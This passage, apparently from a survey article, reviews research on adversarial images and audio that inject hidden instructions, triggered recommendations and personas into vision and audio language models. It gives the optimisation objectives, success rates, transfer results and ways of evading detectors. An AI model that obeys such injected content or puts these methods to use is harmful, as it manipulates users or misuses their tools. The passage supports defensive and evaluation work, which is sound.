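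They also tested a visible patch, a technique from Bailey and colleagues. The attacker can change pixels by any amount, but only inside a square, and moves the square around during fitting so that it works anywhere in the picture. The table gives the share of positive answers, which was 0.18 for the original pictures.

| Treatment | Perturbation across the picture | Visible patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.54 |
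| JPEG compression | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Random noise | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| DiffPure | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Compression removed most of the ordinary attack's effect but barely weakened the patch. Bailey and colleagues had found the same robustness and attributed it to large features in their moving patches that people could recognise, including text and objects, which survive both noise and compression. But these patches are easy to see, since a moving patch had to cover about half of the picture to force an exact sentence reliably.

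Zhang and colleagues' text and table disagree about random noise. They write that noise gave results similar to compression and that all three treatments blocked the ordinary attack, but their table shows more positive answers with noise than without it, and almost as many negative ones (32% against 33%). Either the table or the text is wrong, so the experiment is no evidence that noise helps. DiffPure did best overall, but it relies on pictures being like those its generator was trained on, and a company may have to retrain it for others.

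Attackers who know that a service compresses images can include compression in their search for a perturbation and find one that survives it. Zhang and colleagues left open whether such a perturbation could also be hard to notice. Filters that check a chatbot's output for dangerous content can miss the attack, because a slanted answer may contain nothing dangerous.

The researchers also tested a way to detect altered pictures. The defender makes several edited copies of an incoming picture, for example by flipping it or changing its colours, then compares the encoder's vectors for the copies and the original. The edits may disrupt a finely tuned perturbation, so an altered picture should match its copies less closely than an ordinary one does. On MiniGPT-4, the average similarity was 0.860 for ordinary pictures and 0.605 for altered ones. The gap was smaller on InstructBLIP, at 0.496 and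 0.310. On LLaVA, the averages were 0.452 and 0.396, and the ranges overlapped so much that the check would often be wrong. The paper doesn't report how many harmless pictures the check would flag, which a service handling millions of uploads would need to know.

### Other models, old and new

To measure transfer, Zhang and colleagues tested images fitted to MiniGPT-4 on five other models. On four open ones, the share of positive answers rose from 11–26% with the original pictures to 31–47% with the fitted ones. These four models are closely related, though. Two are other versions of MiniGPT-4, and all four use language models from the Llama family.

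The method also favours the attack, because the researchers saved ten versions of each perturbation during fitting and reported the one that worked best. This may explain a strange result on InstructBLIP, where images fitted to MiniGPT-4 produced negative answers 42% of the time, while images fitted to InstructBLIP itself did so only 18% of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the test, was barely affected. Positive answers fell from 28% with the original pictures to 23%, and negative ones rose from 5% to 6%. The only large change was in neutral answers, which rose from 67% to 83%. The researchers count that as successful transfer, but slight degradation of the picture might also make a model's description flatter. For this reason, *VisInject* (2026), which evaluates images designed to work whatever the user asks, separates disrupting an answer from injecting chosen content.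 The 39% average that Zhang and colleagues report for positive tone excludes GPT-4o.

Bailey and colleagues had even less success transferring images between models. Images that made LLaVA output an exact sentence never worked on another open model, BLIP-2. Fitting one image to two models at once gave success rates of 99.8% and 80.6% on those two, but 0% on BLIP-2.

More recent work suggests that transfer depends on what the attacker wants to change. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, a separate group at ETH Zurich, fitted perturbations to public image encoders so that a model would mistake one picture for another. The altered images worked on commercial models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with success rates between 22% and 100% in tests of mistaken identity and of evading content filters. The researchers note that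 injected instructions, by contrast, transfer unreliably. Mistaken perception can bias an answer, for instance by making a shopping assistant prefer a particular watch. But it can only produce answers the model would normally give about some other picture, which rules out personas that no ordinary photograph would prompt, such as talking like a pirate.

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports better transfer for images that carry instructions. In 66% of trials, the images made a model carry out a different task, even though the attack had not used that model's weights. However, the attacker knows the user's exact question in advance and plants a task instead of a tone.

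The main models targeted by the self-interpreting images all date from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the twelve-objective test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up is *Phi* (2025), which steers a model's preferences in describing landscapes, commenting on food and judging people. Its perturbations are borders or patches that an attacker can add to pictures not used in the fitting, which Zhang and colleagues had proposed as future work. On Llama 3.2, a Meta model from 2024, the perturbations sometimes outperformed a written system prompt.

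In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL, with full access to its weights. A standard image perturbation fitted to one question produced the planted reply 27% of the time for that question and under 2% of the time for unrelated ones. Their improved method raised these rates to 88% and 66%, so newer open models are not immune to altered images. But each planted reply was a fixed text, such as a refusal to help. The method also works by reducing the influence of the user's words on the output, while an attacker who wants to set a tone needs the model to keep responding to those words.

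The original test would be easy to repeat on a current open model, since Zhang and colleagues released their code and needed only a few hours to fit each image.

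## An image that changes answers many turns later

Attackers design a self-interpreting image to slant every answer, so a user who asks several questions has several chances to notice. In February 2026, Schlarmann and Hein, of the University of Tübingen, described an attack they call Visual Memory Injection, in which the image doesn't affect the conversation until the user raises one particular topic.

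In one example conversation, the user shows Qwen3-VL a photograph of the Pont du Gard and asks where it is. The model correctly places it in France. The user then asks 25 unrelated questions, from how to organise an email inbox to how peer review works at conferences, and gets ordinary answers. Finally, the user asks which stock to buy, and the model recommends buying GameStop immediately.

### How the picture reaches the last answer

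A picture from the first message usually stays in the context, but to save time, chat software reuses stored results instead of processing the picture again for every reply. The software keeps these results, called keys and values, for each position in the conversation in the KV cache, and the model uses them as it writes each new token. At turn 27, the picture's keys and values are as available to the model as those of the question the user has just typed.

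The picture could also affect later answers indirectly. The model wrote all its earlier replies with the picture in its context, so their wording or their stored values might carry the influence forward. In dialogue poisoning, the wording of the first reply visibly carries it forward.

Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues separated the two routes in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (October 2026). They hid the picture from the model when the trigger question arrived but left the rest of the conversation in place, including the stored values. The attack's success rate fell to 0%, and the model declined to give a recommendation, as it normally does when a user asks which stock to buy. The original attack therefore depends on the model still having access to the picture when the question arrives.

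### Fitting one picture to two answers

Schlarmann and Hein assume that the attacker has the model's weights and posts the altered picture on social media or a stock photo site. The attacker chooses two question-and-answer pairs. One is the anchor, an innocent question $q_a$ about the picture with its proper answer $a$. The other is the trigger question $q_b$ with the planted answer $b$. Write $x$ for the original picture, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $c_k$ for a conversation of $k$ turns that comes before the trigger. The search is then

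$$\max_{\delta}\; \log P(a \mid q_a,\, x+\delta) + \log P(b \mid c_k \,\|\, q_b,\, x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$$

The first term keeps the opening answer normal, which the researchers call benign anchoring. A search with only the second term tends to find images that make the model give the planted answer to every question. Requiring a correct answer to the opening question rules those images out, because the perturbation must then produce different answers to different questions.

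The second term is there because the attacker doesn't know when the trigger question will come. An image fitted to one conversation length may fail at another, so the search varies $k$. It starts with only the anchor question and answer before the trigger, adds another exchange after every five steps, and returns to the shortest conversation after the longest. The researchers call this context-cycling. The longest conversation in the search has eight turns: the anchor, six unrelated questions and the trigger.

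The model wrote the filler replies in these practice conversations before any attack, and they stayed fixed. During testing, the model wrote every reply with the altered picture in context, so the attack had to work with conversation history it had not been fitted to.

### Forty pictures, four recommendations

The researchers attacked Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, three open models with about eight billion parameters each. They used 20 everyday photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, and 20 photographs of striking but little-known landmarks, which they chose because people might upload such pictures to find out where they were taken.

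| Topic | Pictures | Anchor question | Planted recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Everyday scenes | Asks for a caption | Motorola Moto G56 |
| Car | Everyday scenes | Asks for a caption | Apple iCar, which does not exist |
| Party | Landmarks | Asks where the place is | National Freedom Party |
| Stock | Landmarks | Asks where the place is | GameStop |

Up to 25 questions from one of three lists separated the anchor from the trigger. The first list included the six questions from the fitting. The second covered similarly mixed topics but shared no questions with the first. The third was one long discussion of a holiday, which moved from Crete to Athens to Thailand. Including the anchor and the trigger, the longest conversations had 27 turns and more than 10,000 tokens.

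### Counting only hidden successes

A high rate of planted answers would mean little if the model also brought up GameStop while discussing beaches. Schlarmann and Hein's success measure therefore combines two conditions:

$$s_\wedge = s_{\text{target}} \wedge s_{\text{context}}$$

The target condition requires the final answer to contain the planted name, with no refusal and no competing name. A reply that recommended the Motorola and compared it with a Samsung would fail. The context condition covers every earlier reply, so a single related keyword in 25 replies makes the whole conversation count as a failure.

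A disturbed answer alone earns nothing under this measure, unlike the success rates of 60–80% for universal image attacks that *VisInject* criticises.

Four people checked a sample of 28 final answers and 28 earlier replies. They agreed with the automatic check for the target every time, and found the earlier replies helpful and appropriate in 95.2% of cases. The sample came only from conversations already scored as successes, so it is good evidence that the measure rarely counts a failure as a success, but it doesn't show how often the measure misses a success.

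The context condition also checks only for keywords, so odd replies can pass. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL had identified a landmark in Seville. When asked about an email inbox, it began by explaining that the user could not organise one with this picture. In another conversation, it was asked for affordable holiday destinations, and it suggested Seville and mentioned the landmark again. Both replies pass, though an attentive user might wonder why the model kept bringing up the photograph.

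### What worked, and on which models

Schlarmann and Hein plot their success rates as curves, with no table of values. They report some successes for every combination of model and target, including on the two lists of questions not used in the fitting. The attack still worked after more than 10,000 tokens.

Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than the older Qwen2.5-VL, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 was the easiest target in most scenarios. Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 use the same language model, Qwen3-8B, with different image encoders, so their difference in vulnerability probably comes from the encoder or from the training that joined it to the language model. A better language model alone may therefore not give much protection.

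The altered picture can affect an answer even when the attack fails. In a conversation about buying a car, it led Qwen3-VL to recommend an Apple iMac, which the model then described as a desktop computer and not a vehicle. The paper includes this among its examples of successful attacks, although the answer would fail the paper's own test because it lacks the required name. When the models did recommend the planted product, they often invented reasons. Qwen2.5-VL gave a long list of specifications for the Moto G56, a phone released after the model, and most of those the researchers could check were false.

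The trigger is broader than one exact sentence. The researchers reworded both the anchor and the trigger in three ways, for example by asking for a good stock to bet on, and success dropped only slightly. But all the rewordings were still requests for a recommendation. Questions near the topic would better show where the trigger ends. The second list contains two, about what to consider when buying a used car and how ranked-choice voting works, but the paper doesn't report results for individual questions.

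To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers built it up in stages, using Qwen3-VL and the GameStop target:

- Fitting the picture to the planted answer alone, as in their own 2023 attack, failed almost completely after the first turn. This version also leaked the target into other answers most often.
- Benign anchoring reduced the leaks, but the attack still worked only in very short conversations.
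- Putting eight turns of conversation before the trigger during fitting helped considerably at every length.
- Cycling through different lengths gave the best results, especially in longer conversations.

When leaks occurred, they came early. The share of conversations without leaks hardly changed as the conversations grew, so an image that doesn't leak in the first few turns probably won't leak later. Fitting the perturbation for longer did not always help. Going from 500 steps to 2,000 clearly improved the attack, but with 8,000 it did worse on the holiday conversation, which suggests the perturbation had overfitted to the training data.

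The transfer test used two versions of Qwen3-VL, SEA-LION, which was trained further for Southeast Asian languages, and QoQ-Med3, which was trained further for medicine. The pictures worked about as well on both as on Qwen3-VL, but the test covered only the GameStop target.

Schlarmann and Hein left attacks on commercial models as an open problem, and later research has made progress on it. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), which Meta published in September, presents a black-box method for injecting instructions into commercial models through images. The method targets harmful outputs such as exact tool calls, which are commands to connected software, rather than answers that change only when a certain topic comes up.

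Two test conditions favoured the attack. The pictures measured only 224 by 224 pixels, far smaller than most photographs online, and the paper reports no test of compression or resizing. Compression weakened Zhang and colleagues' image-wide perturbations and might weaken these too.

### Removing the picture

The original attack needs the picture to be in the context when the trigger appears, so a service could try to defeat it by dropping old images. Dobre and colleagues showed that an attacker can prepare for this. When fitting the perturbation, their version, Persistent Visual Memory Injection, hides the picture before scoring the planted answer. The perturbation can then succeed only by changing the stored values of the text that follows the picture.

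The test on Qwen3-VL used the same four targets, kinds of pictures and limit of 8/255. The redesigned attack had a combined success rate of about 80–90% for the stock and party targets and 40–60% for the car and phone targets. These figures do not measure the original attack's success rates. The attack worked even when the model could see the picture only while answering the first question.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept the text of a conversation the same and swapped the KV cache. The planted answer appeared only when the cache came from a conversation with the altered input. The attack therefore worked through the cache rather than the text, and a user who reread the whole conversation would find no instruction in it.

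Software could therefore remove the influence by discarding the cache and recomputing it from the text, but many systems avoid this because it takes time and memory. Some services replace long conversations with a summary. If they keep the summary's cached values, an attack designed for that case can survive the replacement.

The basic version of the attack persisted across turns but damaged some ordinary replies. For the phone target, another language model scored their quality at 0.46 on average. Adding a term to the search that rewarded normal replies raised the score to 0.92 and left the success rate largely unchanged.

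### One conditional answer

In the first section's terms, Visual Memory Injection plants a single conditional command. Security researchers call such hidden conditional behaviour a backdoor. Attackers usually plant backdoors during training, but this one leaves the model's weights unchanged and disappears when the conversation ends.

The attacker wants the model to behave normally except on one topic, whereas a persona usually changes behavior across topics. If the chatbot mentions GameStop stock while helping to plan a holiday, the attack is scored as a failure. The scoring software looks only for keywords, so a chatbot that spoke in a different character for 25 turns would still pass.

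A few of the printed replies do sound like someone else. Qwen3-VL wrote that it had personally experienced the smooth handling of the nonexistent iCar, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 wrote that it had bought GameStop shares earlier that day. When a user in another conversation asked how to organise an inbox, Qwen3-VL wrote that it had been refining its own approach to email. Nobody planted these claims to a human life, and they may only be side effects of disturbing the model. The paper doesn't report how often they occur or whether the unaltered pictures also produce them.

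An image can affect an answer after 10,000 tokens of other material, even if the model never stated an instruction. This removes one reason to think a planted character would have to fade. A character might even have an advantage, since each reply in its voice would make the next more likely to stay in character, while Visual Memory Injection has to work despite two dozen ordinary replies.

But a character has to hold at every turn, whereas the planted recommendation is one short sentence that has to appear only once. Bailey and colleagues found such a sentence much easier to force than a belief that affects many answers. If a model stayed in character in 95% of its replies, and each reply were independent, it would stay in character for 25 replies in a row only about 28% of the time. Neither Schlarmann and Hein nor Dobre and colleagues fitted a picture to a style or a character, so how long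 a character would last in practice is unknown.

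## Recordings that change a voice assistant's identity

Audio research has come closer than image research to measuring a planted persona. Chen and colleagues presented their attack, AudioHijack, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. They tried to induce six misbehaviours in audio models, including "persona control". The other five were claiming not to hear the recording, refusing ordinary requests, spreading false facts, delivering phishing links and misusing connected software.

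The victim typically gives the assistant an altered recording and a typed or spoken request, such as to transcribe a meeting or identify a piece of music. Chen and colleagues also describe routes that need no upload. A participant in an online meeting can play altered audio into a call that an AI assistant is following, and self-hosted agents such as OpenClaw fetch media from web pages and chat messages on their own.

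Hou, He and colleagues had already tested five audio models in four attack scenarios (interference, injected instructions, injected context and hijacked judgements) in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, and found large differences between the models. AudioHijack adds a score for persona and uses changes to the audio that listeners are not meant to notice.

### Hidden in the recording, visible in the reply

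AudioHijack relies on dialogue poisoning, like the 2023 recording that made a chatbot keep mentioning Italy. The user may hear nothing odd in the recording, but the planted sentence still appears in the assistant's reply, on the screen or read aloud. This is a bigger problem for an attacker who wants to plant a persona than for one who wants a single action, such as an unauthorised email. The email has already gone out when the user reads the reply, but a persona only works if the user keeps using the assistant after noticing the planted sentence. The exception is an agent that fetched the file on its own, since there may be nobody reading its replies.

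### Fitting a recording to unknown requests

A recording altered to work with one request often fails with another. Chen and colleagues traced this to attention, the weight a model gives each earlier part of its input when it writes the next token. The model gave more weight to the altered recording in successful attacks, while the weight shifted to the user's request in failed ones.

Their search deals with this in two ways. It fits the recording to many practice requests at once, and it penalises recordings that attract too little attention. Write $x$ for the original recording, $\hat{x}$ for the altered one, $c$ for a practice request, $r$ for the attacker's sentence and $\theta$ for the model. The search is then

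$$\min_{\hat{x}} \; \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta(\hat{x}, c),\, r)\big] + \alpha\,\lVert \hat{x} - x * h\rVert_2 + \beta\,\max\{\kappa - W(\hat{x}),\, 0\}$$

The first term, averaged over the practice requests, is large when the model is unlikely to produce the attacker's sentence. The second keeps the recording close to $x * h$, the original with an ordinary room echo $h$ added. The third adds a penalty only when $W$, the average attention on the recording while the model writes the sentence, is below a floor $\kappa$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the last two terms.

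A test on Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from the French company Mistral, compared the effects of varied practice requests and the attention penalty. Recordings fitted to a single pair of requests, one typed and one spoken, succeeded with 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the misbehaviour. Recordings fitted to many requests succeeded with more than 77% for every misbehaviour. The attention penalty added 11 to 33 percentage points to the success rates of the single-pair recordings but only 1 to 14 to those of the others, so most of the benefit came from the variety of practice requests. With just 20 practice requests, the success rate stayed above 64% for every misbehaviour.

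Drawing a model's attention away from the user's request suits some of the six goals better than others. A refusal can be unrelated to what the user asked, but a model with a pirate persona must still answer the question to be a useful assistant. Zhang and colleagues required their altered images to leave the answers relevant. AudioHijack has no such requirement, and its scores don't measure whether the models still did what the user wanted.

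Models that convert sound into numbered codes pose a separate difficulty, because a slight change to the waveform usually leaves the code the same and gives the search no direction to follow. AudioHijack uses the real codes when it runs the model, but calculates how to change the waveform as if the model had used a blend of similar codes, which shifts a little with every small change to the sound.

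### Changes that sound like room echo

Sound in a room reaches a listener directly and then as many weaker reflections from the walls. Audio engineers can capture the delays and strengths of these reflections in a real room and apply them to any recording, so that it sounds as if it was recorded there.

AudioHijack starts from a real echo pattern and adjusts it separately for each short stretch of the recording until the model produces the attacker's sentence. It then smooths the joins between stretches and restores the original loudness. Older methods add a computed signal on top of the recording, which listeners tend to hear as electronic hiss. A distorted echo is easier to mistake for a natural one because its energy follows that of the voice or music. The echo is hardest to notice in music, since most music already contains some reverberation.

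Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 15 recordings of speech, music and other sounds. They rated the speech with PESQ, a standard computed estimate of perceived quality that has a maximum of about 4.5. The echo method scored 3.16, and two versions of the older approach scored 2.23 and 1.18. For music, the altered recording had about 1,000 times the power of the change made to it.

These figures leave out part of the change a listener would hear, because the researchers compared the echo method's output with a copy of the recording that already had a natural echo. Someone who knew the original song might well notice that it now seemed to come from a different room, but they would have little reason to suspect an attack. The study also had no human listeners, so the claim that the changes are imperceptible is based on calculation. Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden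 in Podcasts or Random Videos* calls the audio completely undetectable to the human ear, which nobody had tested.

### What the judges counted as a persona

The two target sentences for persona control are promises to talk like a pirate and to respond like a cat. Each is already written in character, with a bit of sailor's slang or a meow, so a model that produces either one has spoken one line as that persona.

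For each target sentence on each model, the researchers fitted one 15-second recording using 100 practice requests, then tested it on 100 new ones. The five categories that don't involve software tools have ten target sentences in total, which gives 13,000 trials across 13 models, including 2,600 for persona control. Each model's persona score comes from 200 requests but only two recordings, so it is better evidence that the results hold for other requests than that they hold for other recordings.

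The researchers report a judged rate as well as the exact-match rate. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash each received a description of the behaviour and one reply, without the user's request or any later turn, and judged whether the reply clearly and predominantly showed the behaviour. A reply containing only the planted promise would probably pass.

The judges therefore measured only the style of a single reply. Neither sentence gives the model a new name or history, and the study did not test how the model described its identity, whether its decisions changed, or whether it kept its promise on the next turn. It might well have kept it, because the promise stays in the conversation history, as in the 2023 pirate dialogue.

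Across the models, the five categories had average exact-match rates of 89% to 95% and average judged rates of 84% to 94%. Persona control is one of the five, and a chart in the paper gives its score for each model. SpeechGPT, from 2023, was much less vulnerable in every category, with judged rates of 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary of 1,000 sound codes, which gives an attacker few ways to make fine adjustments. Two other models that use codes, GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, have more than 16,300 and were about as vulnerable as the rest. Using a small vocabulary as a defence would also discard detail that a model needs to understand sound.

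A model can produce the planted sentence without acting on it. The models VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni scored slightly lower on false facts because they tended to state the falsehood and then correct it. A model could also promise to meow and then answer normally, but the judges would catch this only if the normal answer came in the same reply.

Most of the further tests used Voxtral-Mini. Attacks using 10-second recordings succeeded at least 75% of the time in every category, and those using 7.5-second recordings at least 63%. The researchers also tested whether a short altered passage could work inside a long file, by changing 15 seconds of clips lasting one to ten minutes and testing them on Google's small Gemma-3n. The judged success rate fell from 97% for the shortest clips to 58% for the longest, but altering 30 seconds of a ten-minute clip raised it to 89%. This experiment tried to make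 the model claim it couldn't hear the recording, so the success rate for injecting a persona might fall faster or more slowly as clips get longer.

### Three commercial voice agents

Chen and colleagues then sent altered recordings to three models that Microsoft and Mistral offer as commercial services. For Phi-4-Multimodal-instruct and Voxtral-Mini-latest, they used recordings fitted to the published versions of those models. For Voxtral-Small-latest, they reused the Voxtral-Mini recordings. The two Voxtral models have the same audio encoder, but Voxtral-Small's language model has 24 billion parameters instead of 3 billion.

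| Misbehaviour (judged success rate) | Phi-4-Multimodal-instruct | Voxtral-Mini-latest | Voxtral-Small-latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming not to hear | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Refusing requests | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| False facts | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Phishing links | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Persona control | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Misusing tools | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

Each cell in the table summarises 50 trials, all using attacks that had already succeeded on the researchers' own copy of a model. The persona scores of 0.53, 0.71 and 0.55 are therefore the share of those attacks that also worked on the commercial service. An attacker who had not tested the recordings first should expect a lower success rate. With 50 trials, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the table doesn't establish that any of the three is more susceptible to a persona than the others.

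Persona control worked fairly well on Voxtral-Small, where phishing almost failed. One likely reason is that errors matter less for a persona, since a garbled promise to talk like a pirate is still recognisable but a web address with a wrong letter is useless. On Microsoft's model, though, persona control scored lowest of the six, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack does not yet generalise well across model families. In a reply quoted by Futurism, Microsoft said the study tested the model directly, while real products usually place it inside an application with further layers of protection. The study did not test such products, so it can't show whether those layers would help. Mistral did not respond when IEEE Spectrum asked both companies for comment.

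### Detecting an altered recording

No defence designed for this attack existed, so Chen and colleagues adapted several from other settings. They first added a warning to the prompt, with examples of harmless and injected replies. On Voxtral-Mini this lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for every category except refusals and phishing, so persona injection succeeded almost as often as before.

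They also had the model review its own reply for signs of an injected instruction. It flagged 28% of the attacks and 4% of the harmless replies. The check worked best on openly malicious behaviour. It hardly ever caught attacks that made the model refuse or say it couldn't hear, since a model might do either for ordinary reasons.

Another idea for detecting these attacks was to change the audio and measure how much the model's output changed, on the theory that changing the audio easily breaks a finely tuned attack. Hiding some of the audio tokens separated attack recordings from harmless ones fairly well, scoring 0.71 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Distorting the waveform, for instance by filtering it, scored below 0.6.

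Measuring the model's attention worked much better, because the attack has to draw attention towards the recording. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the difference between the model's attention to the recording and its attention to the user's request. The classifier caught 93% of the altered recordings, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were altered. The 98% figure depends on the share of altered recordings in the test. Nearly all the recordings a real service handles are harmless, so a larger share of those flagged would be false alarms.

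An attacker who knows about the classifier can lower the floor $\kappa$ and steer attention less strongly. When tested against such attacks, the classifier caught only 69% of them, and their success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. The classifier could still make attacks harder, but running it requires access to the model's internal attention weights, which a company that rents the model usually lacks.

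### From a file to a room

AudioHijack gave the models its recordings as files, so it did not test the scenario that opens Futurism's article, in which a smart speaker picks up an altered video playing in the background. In that scenario, the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone would each change the sound, and they could easily destroy a carefully computed perturbation.

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland measured how much of an attack's effect is lost before the audio reaches the model. They computed short bursts of noise that made Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, output an exact sentence. The sentences were a wake phrase for a voice assistant, a command to delete calendar events and a command to send money. When the model received the noises as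 files, they succeeded in all 12 combinations of sentence, length and loudness, with ten attempts each.

The researchers then played the noise from a laptop and recorded it with a phone. Noises computed in the ordinary way never worked after being re-recorded. To find ones that would, the researchers varied the sound at random during the search, so that only noises that still worked despite the variations would score well.

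| Variations during the search | Success after playing through the air |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Shifts in time | 0% |
| Shifts in time and added noise | 0% |
| Shifts in time and missing frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Removing frequency bands made the biggest difference, presumably because small loudspeakers and phone microphones also weaken some frequencies. The wake phrase worked every time, even when the model's standing instructions were to ignore background noise.

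The percentages again come from ten attempts, and the test favoured the attacker. The model heard only the noise, and an attempt counted as a success if the model wrote the target sentence. A real assistant would still have to treat its own output as a command and carry it out. In the same study, noise played over people's speech made the model mishear them, but the researchers did not try to make it write a chosen sentence under those conditions.

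Nobody has tested whether a recording played across a room can change an assistant's persona. Chen and colleagues planted a promise to change style, but only in audio files. Sadasivan and colleagues did play recordings across a room, but tested only commands and a wake phrase. Their preparation might also work for a sentence announcing a new voice, which is about as long as one asking to delete calendar events. Without such preparation, an AudioHijack recording might not survive being played aloud, because a real room would add a second echo to the one that carries the attack.

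Noises played across a room and recorded are also easy to disrupt. Raising or lowering the sampling rate by a fifth stopped every recorded noise, although the original files still worked. Passing the sound through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, stopped the recorded noises at every setting and nearly all the original files. Noise reduction stopped the recorded noises only at full strength. A service could apply the first two treatments with few resources, but the researchers expect attackers to account for them when searching for effective noises, as the researchers themselves did with time shifts.

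### Speech played over the user's voice

An attacker without the model's weights can speak to the assistant instead of computing perturbations. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, posted July 2026) studied commands that an attacker plays while the user is talking. For the attack to work, the human listener must miss or misunderstand the command, and the model must follow it while also hearing the user.

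The researchers prepared 200 pairs of instructions, each with a harmless request and a hostile one, and disguised the hostile speech in ten ways. Two were meant to be inaudible, including DolphinAttack, an older technique that puts speech on an ultrasonic signal, which a microphone's electronics turn back into ordinary sound. Five distorted the speech so that it resembled noise. The other three left it audible but hard to follow, by speeding it up or using a dialect or a foreign language. The researchers also boosted the hostile speech and opened it with wording that resembled a system notice about a new task.

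They tested 11 agents in a sandbox with simulated tools. Another language model, Qwen-Max, helped judge from the replies and tool calls whose instruction the agent had followed. Across all agents and disguises, the hostile command succeeded in 49.37% of trials. It succeeded most often against Gemini 3 Pro, at 69.10% on average, and least often against the much less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 26.95%.

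Flash-Lite's low figure is weak evidence that it is safe. Without any attack, it carried out the user's request only 42% of the time, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that misunderstands its user will also misunderstand an attacker, so an assistant that understands speech better may well be easier to hijack in this way. Liu and colleagues tested too few models to separate the effect of speech understanding from that of other differences between the models.

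The attacks also reduced the share of the user's harmless requests that the agents completed, from an average of 76% to 25%. When the hostile speech covered more than three quarters of the user's speech, the share often fell below 20%. An assistant that stops doing its job attracts attention, and a planted persona is of little use to an attacker if the user gives up on the conversation.

But under some attacks, models followed both the attacker's command and the user's request. With the high-frequency disguise, Gemini 3 Pro followed the hostile command in 86.5% of trials and the user's request in 51%. These add up to more than 100%, so it must have done both in at least 37% of trials. A persona attack would need this kind of result, because the model has to take on the attacker's instruction and still help the user.

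Liu and colleagues tested hostile instructions to take actions, such as transferring money, changing settings or sending out private data, but none to change the assistant's identity. An attacker could speak an instruction to change style as easily as a command to send a message, and the model would probably be at least as willing to follow it because it looks harmless. The benchmark scores only the response to one mixed recording, so it doesn't measure whether the model would still follow the instruction several requests later.

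In physical tests with the loudspeaker half a metre from the device, the average success rate fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it was turned by 90 degrees. Commands in a foreign language worked at the greatest distances. On three additional models, they succeeded in 10 of 12 trials at two to five metres, but this is very little evidence because each model was tested only once at each distance.

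The researchers also attacked a phone built around the Doubao assistant, with 20 volunteers from their laboratory as users. Each volunteer asked for the weather and a travel route, without knowing when or how an attack would come. The inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few people noticed anything. Pulse-like sounds worked well, but most people heard them. People often noticed speech in a dialect but didn't understand it. In a separate demonstration, the phone shared its live location and sent the link to the attacker by text message. This is the strongest evidence that attacks through the air can work on a product people can buy, but the inaudible version needed a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker.

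### Separating the speakers

The user and the attacker usually have different voices, and Liu and colleagues built a defence that relies on this difference. Software separates the main voice from the rest of the incoming sound, compares the two voices, and transcribes the weaker track. The system blocks the request if that track is loud enough, comes from a different speaker and contains meaningful words. The user doesn't have to register a voice beforehand.

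| Disguise | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound (DolphinAttack) | 82% | 34% |
| High frequency | 71% | 2% |
| Pulse | 76% | 25% |
| Noise texture | 49% | 6% |
| Scrambled spectrum | 33% | 2% |
| Inverted spectrum | 8% | 1% |
| Whisper | 6% | 1% |
| Foreign language | 72% | 29% |
| Dialect | 56% | 19% |
| Changed speed | 42% | 20% |

The average falls from 49% to about 14%. On Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the only model on which the researchers compared defences, speaker separation also did better than two kinds of written warning in the prompt. The last step checks for meaningful words, whether or not they are dangerous, so it should treat a spoken instruction to change persona like any other command.

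The defence also causes false alarms because it does not take content into account. The researchers mixed 200 harmless requests with recorded background sound from each of six places. The defence wrongly blocked none in a station and at most 1.5% in traffic, on a bus or in a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room where several people were talking. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious request, and admit that this has a real drawback. In the meeting room, the assistant would ask for confirmation of about one harmless request in three.

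An attacker can also remove the difference between the voices by replaying or cloning the user's speech. AudioHijack avoids the check by changing the echo of a recording instead of adding a second speaker. Recordings of meetings and podcasts, which are among the most natural carriers for AudioHijack, often contain several voices, so an assistant that blocked every extra speaker would be useless for them.

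## Hostile content in the screenshots of computer-use agents

A computer-use agent decides what to click from a screenshot, which combines text and images from the website, its advertisers and other strangers in one grid of pixels. Software can often tell a user's voice from an attacker's, but a screenshot has no equivalent clue to who supplied each part. Researchers have attacked these agents with readable pop-ups, doctored advertisements and pixel changes that people hardly notice. Every attack in this section planted a command, such as to click or upload a file, rather than a persona.

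### How an agent buys a pair of glasses

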